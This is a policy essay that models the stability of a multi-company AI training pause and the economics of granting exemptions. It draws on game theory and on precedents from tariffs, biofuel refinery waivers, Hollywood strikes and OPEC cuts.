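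A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, after accounting for the effect of its departure, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a cartel that is stable in both senses, though it may be small. In their worked example, the stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has four or more firms, so 97 firms in an industry of 100 would stay outside.

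Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied this reasoning to treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. The FAO study works through an early version of his model with ten countries that share a pollution problem. Without a treaty, each country has a net benefit of 3,800. Under a treaty with three members, each member gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 if it joined, so it stays out. This stable three-member treaty raises the total for all ten countries from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would have raised it to 200,000.

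The same test can be applied to the five AI companies, assuming the members decide together each period whether pausing still benefits them. With four members, each receives 2. If one left, the other three would each receive −1 by continuing to pause, so they would stop. The company that left would then receive 0, so it prefers to stay. The fifth company receives 8 outside the pause and would receive 5 inside, so it prefers not to join. The stable pause therefore has four members and one company that trains.

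That makes a single exemption look less harmful, because the comparison between 0.375 and 0.667 assumed that a universal pause was possible. If one of the five companies was never going to join voluntarily, the other four lose nothing by exempting it. They could threaten to call off the pause unless all five take part, but they would probably not follow through, since each gains 2 by going ahead. The fifth company can therefore hold out. A second exemption, however, would leave each company still pausing worse off than if everyone trained.

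All of this assumes that no outside authority enforces the pause. As Barrett points out, firms whose agreement is legal can put it in a contract and rely on the courts. A fine or a damages award lowers T. With one company exempt, a penalty of 4 that was certain to be imposed would cancel the gain from a breach, so even an impatient company would comply. With two exempt, a penalty of 5 would do the same, but the law would then be keeping companies in a pause that left each of them worse off by 1 per period, and all three would have good reason to lobby for its repeal.

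### If one breach can win the race

In the model, the punishment for a breach is that the pause ends and every company resumes training. This deters a company only if it would be worse off afterwards. Suppose that a period of secret training has some chance, q, of giving the breaching company a lead large enough to keep receiving T even after its rivals resume. The critical discount factor is then the earlier one divided by 1 − q. If q is 20%, it rises from 0.375 to 0.469 for a universal pause, and from 0.667 to 0.833 for a pause with one exemption. No level of patience can sustain a universal pause once q reaches 62.5%, or a pause with one exemption once q reaches about 33%.

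How well a threat to resume training deters companies from breaking a pause depends largely on whether a short lead in AI can be decisive. People who expect AI systems to speed up AI research tend to think it can, because an early lead would widen by itself. If they are right, such threats are weak, and a pause has to rely on preventing breaches or catching them early.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill after subtracting precautions. The more precautions the winner has taken, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes how much skill matters compared with cutting corners (µ) and how much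 the teams dislike losing to one another, called enmity (e).

If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ ≥ en. Suppose µ and e are both 1, where e = 1 means that a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team in a field of five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, but taking less care improves its odds as much as it would in a field of two.

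The model does not include a pause, but it suggests that a second exemption could have a very different effect from the first. A single exempt company whose rivals had really stopped would win regardless, so it could take every precaution. If a second company were also exempt, the two would race each other. This is an argument for exempting one company rather than two, and it might favour one exemption over no pause at all. The argument depends on the exempt company being sure that nobody is secretly training, and on its rivals trusting it with what it would gain by winning. Neither seems likely among the present companies.

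Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If all the teams know one another's skill, the risk in the same example rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, conclude that openness about capabilities makes restraint easier. In the 2013 model, the teams race once and have no agreement to protect, so knowing about a close rival only leads them to take more risks. But in the 2026 model, companies can respond to a breach if they can see it. Publishing each company's progress would therefore be more useful during a pause than before one.

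### Unequal companies

Real developers differ in size, skill and patience, so it matters which one is exempt. If the exempt company is so far behind that it takes no customers or staff from the four that pause, they lose only the safety its pause would have added, so R is 3 and the critical discount factor is 0.5. If it is a leader that takes 2 from each of them, R falls to 1 and the critical discount factor rises to 0.833. If it takes 3, R is 0 and the pause is no longer worth anything to the others. Exempting the strongest company can therefore do as much damage as exempting several weak ones.

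Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy favours the laggard. The company that is behind always races, while the leader may hold back until the laggard catches up, and then they go forward together. A leader accepts this if the danger is serious and safety research isn't too far behind. If safety research is very far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it, so it races on. Unlike a permanent exemption for small firms, the laggard's freedom to train lasts only until the companies are level.

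Companies also differ in patience, and whether a pause holds depends on its least patient member. If four companies have a δ of 0.9 and one has 0.6, a universal pause holds, since all of them are above 0.375. One permanent exemption raises the threshold to 0.667, and the impatient company breaches unless it is the one exempted. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, studied a similar problem in price-fixing and derived an arrangement in which the impatient firms start with the largest share of the market and gradually hand it over to the patient ones. Companies in a pause might likewise let an impatient member train early in return for holding back later, but they would have to believe that it would still hold back once it had trained.

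### Pauses that end on a known date, and pauses that go on too long

The thresholds apply only if nobody knows when the pause will end. Suppose instead that everyone knows it will last exactly four periods. In the fourth, companies have no future cooperation to lose, so they all train. Everyone can foresee this, so holding back in the third period won't secure cooperation in the fourth, and the companies train in the third as well. The same reasoning applies to the second period and then the first, which implies that a pause with a known end date never starts.

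This logic is too strict for most real cases. Companies that expect to negotiate further pauses, or that answer to the same regulator, still have something to lose by cheating on the last day. A pause of a few weeks may also hold companies back too little for any of them to bother cheating. Still, the logic is a reason to end a pause at a milestone, as Pachocki proposed, so that no company knows in advance which period will be the last. But as the milestone gets closer, each company will think the end more likely, and its effective δ will fall. An exemption that didn't break the pause in its first year might therefore break it in its last months.

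A pause also becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Companies keep buying chips during the pause, so a country could cheat faster with each month that passes. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped, but by month 24 it would need less than six. This leaves the other country less time to respond, so deterring a breach takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

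Gan took many of these inputs from a scenario, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan's model also has no exemptions, but in the five-company model an exemption reduces what each member gains from the pause, and in Gan's model that gain limits how much monitoring the parties will pay for. An exemption that benefited neither country would therefore make the pause end sooner. The pause would also end sooner if the two countries were evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American AI companies are closer to one another than Gan's two countries are, so a pause among them might have even less time.

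### If the companies are frightened enough

In the model, each company's pause is worth 2 to every company. Someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously might think that far too low. If the value is v instead, a company that pauses gains v in safety but loses 5, plus 1 to each rival that trains. For pausing to benefit the company, v must be above 5 if all four rivals pause and above 9 if all four train.

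When v is above 9, every company pauses whatever the others do, so an exemption doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to pause. Below 5, the companies are in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 5 and 9, each company wants to pause only if enough others do, so a single exemption can do great harm. Suppose v is 5.5. If all four rivals pause, a company prefers to pause too, without any threat. If one rival is exempt and trains, a company that pauses loses 6 and gains 5.5. Each remaining company would then rather train, so the pause now needs enforcement.

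Fudenberg and Koh find three similar zones. They use an effective hazard to summarise how risky it is for both companies to race from the point where safety research has caught up. Below a lower cutoff, the companies can't sustain pacing. Above an upper cutoff, they can pace, and racing without limit is no longer an equilibrium, meaning at least one company could do better by changing course. Between the cutoffs, either pacing or racing without limit can be an equilibrium. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, where α is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

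In the middle zone, a company does best to race if its rival always races, as a permanently exempt company would. With only two companies, exempting one would therefore lead both to race throughout the middle zone, even at a danger of 0.9, where both could otherwise have kept pacing. The effect should be weaker in an industry of five companies, where the exempt company is a smaller part of the industry. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, making pacing easier to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

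The AI companies' behavior seems to rule out the highest zone, at least as they see their own interests. If pausing were best whatever rivals did, a company that understood this would already have stopped for good, and none has. Their behavior doesn't show whether they are in the dilemma or in the middle zone, because in either one they would keep training while they doubted that the others would stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual assumption that racing is each side's best choice, arguing that people overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

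Fear can also push companies towards training. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a risk to the participant that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It concludes that unsafe development could arise from the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and not only from a taste for risk. The participants were not companies, faced one opponent each, and put only themselves at risk. But if executives react in the same way, watching an exempt rival pull ahead could tempt them to break the pause sooner than they would for the payoffs alone.

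## Why do companies seek exemptions, and how do they obtain them?

An exemption is valuable mainly because rivals don't have one. In the five-company model, the only company allowed to train receives 8 per period, while each of the four that pause receives 2. The exemption rent, or what a company gains by being exempt while its rivals must pause, is the difference of 6.

If Birch is the only company that would ever ask for an exemption, the rent overstates its gain. Birch would get 5 from a universal pause and 8 from an exemption, a gain of 3. But if Birch expects some company to get the exemption, it will get 2 instead of 5 if it loses, so the stake doubles to 6. A company that would happily have paused with everyone else then has a reason to apply, if only to stop a rival from getting the exemption.

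Each exemption also makes the next one more attractive. A second exemption raises its holder's payoff from 2 to 6, a gain of 4, and a third raises its holder's payoff from −1 to 4, a gain of 5. The first exempt company's payoff falls from 8 to 6 and then to 4, so companies that already hold exemptions have good reason to oppose new ones.

### What a contest for one exemption costs

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of competition for a prize of this kind. Each contestant spends money on lobbying, which it doesn't get back if it loses, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If five companies together spend 10, a company that spends 2 has a 20% chance.

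Suppose a regulator will exempt exactly one of the five companies for one period. A company that spends x while its rivals spend Y in total expects a payoff of 2 + 6x/(x + Y) − x. It keeps spending until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when 6Y/(x + Y)² = 1. The companies are identical, so each spends the same amount and Y = 4x. Each therefore spends 6 × 4/25, or 0.96, and together they spend 4.8, which is 80% of the prize of 6.

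Each company spends 0.96 on lobbying for a one-in-five chance of an exemption worth an extra 6, so it expects 2 + 1.2 − 0.96, or 2.24. It would have received 5 under a pause with no exemption, so it loses 2.76. The exemption itself accounts for 1.8 of that loss, because it reduces the five companies' combined payoff from 25 to 16, and lobbying accounts for the other 0.96. All five would be better off if the drafters had ruled out exemptions, but a company that stopped lobbying while the others continued would expect only 2, so none of them stops.

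Suppose Aspen has better access to officials, so that each unit it spends counts double. Aspen spends 1.48 and wins 56% of the time, while its rivals spend 0.59 each and win 11% of the time. Total spending falls to 3.85 because the rivals spend less, so a less fair contest can waste less money. Aspen's expected payoff is 3.85, still less than the 5 it would get from a universal pause. Its lobbying would have to count for about 3.2 times as much as a rival's before it preferred the contest. In this model, a company that campaigns for an exemption clause must either expect a very large advantage or believe that somebody will get an exemption anyway.

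Real regulators have criteria, and some applicants have good reasons for seeking an exemption. The model fits best where the criteria are vague and officials have a lot of discretion.

### Asking, cheating or changing the definition

A company that wants to keep training could also break the pause in secret, or persuade the drafters to define "training" in a way that excludes its work.

| Route | Cost | Legal risk | Reputation | Who can see it |
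|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for an exemption | Lobbying and legal fees, even if the application fails | Low, if the application is honest | Some criticism for wanting special treatment | Officials, and rivals too if applications are public |
| Train in secret | Hidden computing power and staff who must keep quiet | High under a law; lower under a voluntary promise | Severe damage if the secret comes out | Nobody, until an inspector or whistleblower finds it |
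| Lobby over definitions | Lobbyists and technical experts, mostly before the pause starts | Low | Little damage, since the argument sounds technical | Anyone can read the rule, but few can tell whom it favours |

When every company is pausing, an exemption and a secret breach would each raise one company's payoff from 5 to 8. The gain from a breach lasts only until the other companies discover it and resume training. A company with a fair chance of an exemption should therefore apply for one before cheating. But applying reveals that the company wants to do a training run, so a company that intends to train even if refused may prefer not to apply.

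Lobbying over definitions is probably the safest way for a company to keep training during a pause. A company whose strength is reinforcement learning, for example, would want the pause to cover only pretraining. If it succeeded, it could continue its reinforcement learning without an exemption and without breaching the pause. Its technical argument might even be correct, so an outsider would struggle to tell self-interest from good advice.

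### Political donations and tariff exemptions

No regulator has yet granted exemptions from an AI pause, so evidence on how companies obtain them must come from other industries. In July 2018 the US government began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301, a trade law, and let importers apply for exemptions on individual products. The published criteria favoured importers who would suffer serious harm or who couldn't buy a substitute elsewhere.

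In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether political spending also mattered. They matched about 7,000 applications to the applicants' donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle. Because this spending predated the tariffs, firms were unlikely to have donated in order to win exemptions. Officials approved 1,022 of the applications (14.6%) and rejected 5,993.

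In a shorter account of the study, Fotak, Lee and colleagues report that successful applicants had given Republicans, who held the White House, an average of $3.80 for every $1 million of the firm's assets, while unsuccessful applicants had given $1.70. Successful applicants had given Democrats $0.31, and unsuccessful applicants had given them $0.57. In a statistical model that controlled for other differences between firms, a one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans was associated with a 3.94-percentage-point higher chance of approval. The same increase in donations to Democrats was associated with a 3.40-point lower chance, and the same increase in lobbying was associated with a 2.15-point higher chance. The lobbying result is the weakest of the three because it lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for the firms' employment.

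Donating to Democrats hurt a firm's application, which led Fotak and colleagues to conclude that politicians were trading favours. Lobbying might help a firm by giving officials useful information, but it is much harder to explain the effect of these donations that way. Merit still counted, since applications that met the published criteria did better. The researchers estimate that without political connections officials would have approved about 928 applications, roughly 9% fewer than they did.

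When officials approved an application, the median firm's market value rose by about $51 million. Donations of $3.80 per $1 million of assets come to about $28,000 for a firm with $7.3 billion of assets, roughly the typical size in the sample. Tullock's model predicts that contestants spend most of the prize, but these donations were a tiny fraction of it. The comparison leaves out lobbying and legal fees, and in 2016 no firm knew that there would be a prize. Fotak and colleagues suggest that firms may also spend little because they could back the losing party and suffer for it. The 4.8 in the five-company contest is therefore better treated as a warning of what could happen than as a forecast.

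The same researchers found no effect of donations or lobbying in a separate programme for exemptions from the Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium. They examined 14,671 requests, of which officials approved almost 89%. They credit the better result to oversight, because the Commerce Department posted requests publicly, invited comments and answered to an inspector general. That may be right, but donations also have little room to improve a company's chances when officials approve so many requests.

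Rivals seemed to influence decisions. Early figures in the Mercatus Center's *Investigating Product Exclusion Requests for Section 232 Tariffs* show that officials approved 59% of steel requests that drew no objection and 13% of those that drew at least one. For aluminium the figures were 57% and 9%. A fair process would produce some gap, because the exemption was meant for metal that no American producer could supply, and a producer that could supply it had good grounds to object. But *Watchdog Finds Tariff Exclusion Process May Unfairly Favor Objectors* (Williams, 2019) reports that the inspector general found evidence of unofficial contacts that may have given objectors undue influence.

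The government stopped taking these requests on 10 February 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum*. The Commerce Department later asked American producers instead to suggest which competing products it should tax. In one round it granted virtually all the producers' requests, covering 407 categories of goods, according to Bloomberg Law's *Steel Importers Battle Their Competitors for Tariff Relief*. AI companies could similarly lobby to have a pause cover a rival's work. If Birch and Cedar are both exempt, Birch gains 2 by getting Cedar's exemption cancelled.

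### Small refineries

The US Renewable Fuel Standard shows how an exemption can grow, disappear and come back. The standard requires refiners and fuel importers to blend set amounts of biofuel into their fuel or buy credits. Congress exempted small refineries until 2011 and let them petition to extend the exemption if they faced "disproportionate economic hardship". Congress never defined the phrase, according to *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which decides the petitions.

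The EPA granted fewer than 10 refinery exemptions a year for 2013 to 2015, nearly 20 for 2016 and then more than 30, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EPA refinery exemptions reduced renewable fuel blending requirements in 2018*. An EPA table in the records of the U.S. Supreme Court shows the exempt volume of petrol and diesel rising from 1.98 billion gallons for 2013 to 17.05 billion for 2017. Officials had loosened the test for exemptions. Congress told the Department of Energy to recommend a half exemption for any refinery that met either of two measures of hardship, although some earlier decisions had required both. The EPA then granted full exemptions wherever the department recommended half.

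In 2022 the agency reversed itself and denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries. It reasoned that every refiner pays the same price for credits and passes the cost on to customers, so none suffers special hardship. A federal appeals court threw out those denials in 2024, partly because the agency hadn't proved that small refineries recovered their costs. The EPA (2025) resumed granting exemptions in August 2025, with full exemptions for 63 of 175 petitions and half exemptions for 77. A year later it granted full exemptions for 18 of 34 petitions and half exemptions for 11. Over about a decade, the agency had applied the same phrase in the law to grant a handful of exemptions a year, then dozens, then none, and then dozens again.

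The EPA's latest decisions on biofuel exemptions followed a week of intense lobbying by farm groups and oil companies, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*. The timing doesn't prove that lobbying changed the outcome. Refineries owned by Marathon Petroleum and Chevron were among those exempted. They were eligible because the legal limit of 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day applies to each refinery, regardless of its owner's size. A pause that exempted small AI laboratories would need to include parent companies when measuring a laboratory's size.

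The exemptions covered 1.76 billion credits, compared with the EPA's March estimate of about 990 million. The agency now plans to add the extra 770 million to what the remaining refiners owe, Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) explains. The American Petroleum Institute had complained that an earlier transfer of this kind rewarded exempt refineries at the expense of the majority, according to Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power*. A regulator could shift the burden this way under a pacing scheme that rationed AI training, but not under a full pause, because companies that have stopped training can't cut back any further.

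Late decisions also hurt refineries that had complied. Some handed over their credits on time and won an exemption years later, but the EPA returned the credits after they had expired, according to ALL4's *U.S. EPA Processes Renewable Fuel Standard Small Refinery Exemption Backlog*. If an AI regulator granted exemptions retroactively, a company with a pending application would have a reason to continue its training run until the regulator decided.

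### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when companies get regulators to serve the industry's interests at the public's expense. It doesn't require an exemption, because firms tend to welcome restrictions that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Fotak and colleagues trace this idea to the economist George Stigler.

David Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants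 a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's November essay, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

Sacks made his fullest argument in a 13 September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is widening, so they can slow down whenever they like. In his view, they don't need a cartel, an approval process or evaluators to police competitors who are further behind. He added that slowing down is good business, because customers want predictable models and the companies face large liability claims if their products enable a serious cyberattack.

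If the two leaders really are far ahead, a pause needs only two participants and is much easier to sustain than one with five. But each would still worry about the other. Sacks told them to agree not to build superintelligence and to stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption, though such an agreement might well require one.

In his September essay Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even though this brought accusations of regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that the company had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gave no dollar figure in the essay. The pretraining delay and the halt to general releases of new frontier models are better evidence, because Anthropic adopted both without waiting for its rivals. But nobody outside the company has measured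 what they cost, and it may have been little if Sacks is right that caution pays.

Several critics concede that Anthropic's motive may be genuine. Sacks said in March 2026 that the company might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic’s Regulatory Plot* (2026). Albergotti, who covers the industry, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Amodei may have some good intentions. But HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that even kind people follow their interests, and points to a stock-market valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

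The plan could enrich the people proposing it even if they are sincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Closed-model companies also stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both predictions are reasonable but untested, since Congress has not passed the plan.

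The waiting period is least open to this charge. It would bind only frontier developers, including Anthropic, so it would create no exemption rent for Anthropic and give smaller companies time to catch up. Audits and licences are more open to the charge because of the fixed costs that Sacks objects to.

The choice of evaluators matters too. The American Conservative notes that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, gets some of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and these ties don't show that it has favoured anyone. But if evaluators helped decide who could keep training, rivals would suspect that Anthropic had the kind of access Aspen had in the unequal contest, and they might lobby harder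 or refuse to join the pause.

### Lobbying over AI law

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. A company could renew each two-year waiver four times, for ten years in all. The American Prospect's *Ted Cruz Attempts to Exempt Big Tech From the Law* (2025) quotes campaigner Anna Aurilio saying that large technology companies had been pushing to be exempt from the law. A lobbying record would be stronger evidence than this accusation from an opponent.

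Lobbying on the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is better documented. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists are backing provisions in the bill. Its heaviest requirement, continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation, applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. OpenAI would almost certainly meet those thresholds, and a company that wanted only to burden small rivals would be unlikely to choose them. But the bill would also override some state laws, and its private assessors might suit OpenAI better than the mandatory government review that Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers. OpenAI's support could therefore reflect concern for safety, self-interest, or both.

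AI companies came closest to winning relief from a government restriction in the summer of 2026. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). The restrictions covered access and release, not training, and the companies may have had good answers to the government's concerns. But the process had no statutory test like the one for refineries and no public docket like the one for steel, so rivals had no formal way to object.

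## What happened when strikes, cartels and earlier moratoria granted exemptions?

Strikes, cartels and international moratoria are closer to an AI pause than the exemptions that importers and refiners seek from governments. In a strike, cartel or moratorium, many parties hold back together and each relies on the others to keep doing so, whereas importers and refiners have made no promises to one another. Most of these joint restraints have exempted someone.

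How an exemption affects the other parties depends largely on how a party qualifies for it. A party earns an exemption by accepting the restraint's goal and giving something up in return. Unearned exemptions go to parties that are suffering hardship, have a legal right to refuse, or are too important for the others to lose.

| Restraint | Who could continue | How they qualified | Earned? |
|---|---|---|---|
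| Actors' strike, 2023 | Independent producers | They accepted all the union's terms | Yes |
| Writers' strike, 2007–08 | Companies that signed side deals | They accepted the guild's terms | Yes |
| OPEC cuts from 2017 | Libya and Nigeria | Violence had reduced their output | No |
| OPEC cuts from 2017 | Iran, up to a ceiling | It was recovering from sanctions and bargained hard | No |
| Whaling moratorium | Norway | It lodged a formal objection | No |
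| Whaling moratorium | Japan, until 2019 | Its own government issued research permits | No |
| US pause on funding virus research, 2014–17 | 10 of 21 projects | Officials approved them case by case | No, though the work had to serve the public |

### Actors and writers

SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 American performers and broadcasters, went on strike on 14 July 2023 against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. Screenwriters in the Writers Guild of America (WGA) had been on strike against the same companies since 2 May.

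SAG-AFTRA allowed producers outside the AMPTP to apply for an interim agreement that let the union's members work on a particular film or series during the strike. The producer had to accept every term the union was seeking, including those the AMPTP had rejected. The terms included an 11% rise in minimum pay and a share of streaming revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA moves to rein in controversial side deals with independent producers* (2023).

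The union had approved more than 200 agreements by mid-August. At the Toronto film festival in September, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said it had received around 1,200 applications and processed roughly 400, Screen Daily reports. Staff checked that each production was independent of the AMPTP. The union acknowledged making exceptions where the law required them, including for the series *Tehran*.

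In a letter to members, SAG-AFTRA insisted that an interim agreement was a contract and not a waiver. The agreements let its members and film crews pay their rent, and every producer that signed helped show that the union's demands were affordable. The union also expected the agreements to put competitive pressure on the studios, since everyone except the AMPTP companies could make films with its members.

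An exemption usually hurts the parties that hold back, but in the last argument it has the opposite effect. The independent producers took actors away from the studios, the companies the union wanted to pressure.

Many strikers still resented the agreements. Some asked why stars such as Anne Hathaway and Kevin Costner were working while others picketed. Critics also expected AMPTP companies to eventually distribute many of the exempt films. The union replied that its revenue-sharing terms would make this unfeasible until the whole industry had a deal. Screen Daily reported that Viola Davis withdrew from the film *G20* even though the union had approved it. SAG-AFTRA later acknowledged in a letter that some members had faced negative comments for working on approved projects.

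The writers had a more practical objection, which was that interim agreements could allow actors to film scripts WGA members had finished before the writers' strike began, making that strike less effective. The WGA itself was offering no interim agreements. After talks between the two unions, SAG-AFTRA announced on 14 August that it would no longer approve WGA-covered projects made in the United States. Such projects had made up 15% to 20% of approvals, or between 30 and 40 of the first 200. Those already approved kept their agreements, according to TheWrap. Two governments that each paused their own AI companies could run into the same problem, because an exemption in one country would make the pause more costly for companies in the other.

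The WGA had taken the opposite approach in its previous strike. In December 2007, eight weeks in, it signed an interim agreement with David Letterman's production company, Worldwide Pants (Los Angeles Times, *Guild, 2 CBS shows reach accord*, 2007). The company accepted terms that the guild had been ready to offer the studios before talks broke down, including payments for internet use (Los Angeles Times, *WGA releases details on Letterman pact*, 2008). Lionsgate, Marvel Studios, The Weinstein Company and others followed, bringing the number of signatories to 13, according to a press release from the Writers Guild of America, East.

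The guild's leaders conceded that the first deal put few writers back to work. They hoped that companies without a deal would face a growing competitive disadvantage and come to terms, according to World Screen's *Writers Guild Seeks Further Individual Deals with Studios*. The AMPTP dismissed the agreements as "sideshows", but they caused some division among employers. World Screen's *Writers Guild, United Artists Ink Agreement* reports that United Artists signed, while MGM, which was letting the AMPTP negotiate for it, publicly disagreed with the decision.

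The two strikes with exemptions were shorter than the one without, but the strikes differed in so many other ways that it is hard to tell whether the exemptions shortened them. The writers' strike of 2007–08, which had side deals, lasted about 100 days, and the actors' strike, which had interim agreements, lasted 118 days. The writers' 2023 strike had no side deals and lasted 148 days.

In 2023 the studios settled first with the writers, who had granted no exemptions, and returned to talks with the actors only on 2 October, 80 days into the actors' strike. If the interim agreements put pressure on the studios, it was not enough to bring them back quickly. SAG-AFTRA also used interim agreements in its next video-game strike. That strike lasted more than ten months, even though 49 companies had signed agreements covering more than 120 games by the eve of one round of talks, according to SAG-AFTRA's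 *Game-Makers Eagerly Sign on to Agreements*.

### Could an AI company earn an exemption?

The nearest equivalent in AI would be to let a company train if it first met the safety conditions the pause was meant to bring about. The company might have to admit embedded evaluators, secure its model's weights and show that people could monitor the finished model.

In the five-company model, suppose Birch's safeguards are so good that its training adds no danger. Its four rivals still lose 1 each in customers and staff, but they keep the 2 in shared safety that they would lose under an ordinary exemption, so each receives 4 instead of 2. If Cedar then breaches, it receives 8. Assuming that everyone would go back to 0 if the pause collapsed, the critical discount factor is (8 − 4)/(8 − 0), or 0.5, compared with 0.667 under an ordinary exemption and 0.375 under a universal pause. Exempting Birch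 for its safeguards therefore raises the factor less than half as much as an ordinary exemption would, but a pause without exemptions is still easier to sustain.

Birch would receive 10 minus the cost of its safeguards, so it would prefer the exemption to a universal pause if the safeguards cost less than 5. Its rivals could apply on the same terms. If they all qualified, the pause would become a safety standard, which might be what supporters of the pause wanted.

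Exemptions were easier to earn in the strikes than they would be in AI, for two reasons. The union could read the signed contract to confirm that a producer had accepted its terms. Nobody can yet check so simply that a frontier model will be safe, and if they could, there would be less need for a pause. Accepting the union's terms was also fairly cheap, because producers knew the terms were temporary. When the strike ended, SAG-AFTRA (2023) explained that the interim agreements would from then on follow the final contract. An AI company that spent heavily on safeguards could not get its money back if the final rules turned out weaker.

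The unions were also withholding their own members' labour to force concessions from the studios, which could end the strike at any time by agreeing to better terms. An AI pause has no opponent who can end it by giving in, and the companies that hold back are the ones that lose ground to an exempt rival. When the actors' strike ended, everyone could go back to work on the same day. An actor who had made an independent film in September had earned some money but gained no lasting advantage over those who hadn't. An exempt AI company would still have its new model after the pause, and could use it to build the next one.

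### Oil producers

In September 2016, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, agreed in Algiers to limit their combined output to between 32.5 and 33 million barrels a day to raise the price of oil. They granted hardship exemptions to Libya and Nigeria, where violence had badly damaged the oil industry.

Iraq soon asked for an exemption too. Its oil minister argued on 23 October that the country was fighting "a vicious war" against Islamic State and had also lost production to conflict, according to The Energy Year's *Iraq seeks oil production cut exemption* (2016). Another official thought Iraq would be producing 9 million barrels a day without its wars. But Iraq was already OPEC's second-largest producer, at more than 4.77 million barrels a day, and expected output to rise again that month.

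Iran also wanted an exemption because it was recovering from international sanctions. Exempting all four countries would have left more than a third of OPEC's production outside the plan. The oil consultant Olivier Jakob joked that OPEC now stood for the "Organization of Producers Exempt from Cuts." According to World Oil's *Saudi Arabia faces deeper cuts as Iraq opts out of OPEC deal* (2016), Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, could either cut more itself and lose customers or accept a weaker deal and lose credibility. In the worst case, it would have had to cut more than a million barrels a day.

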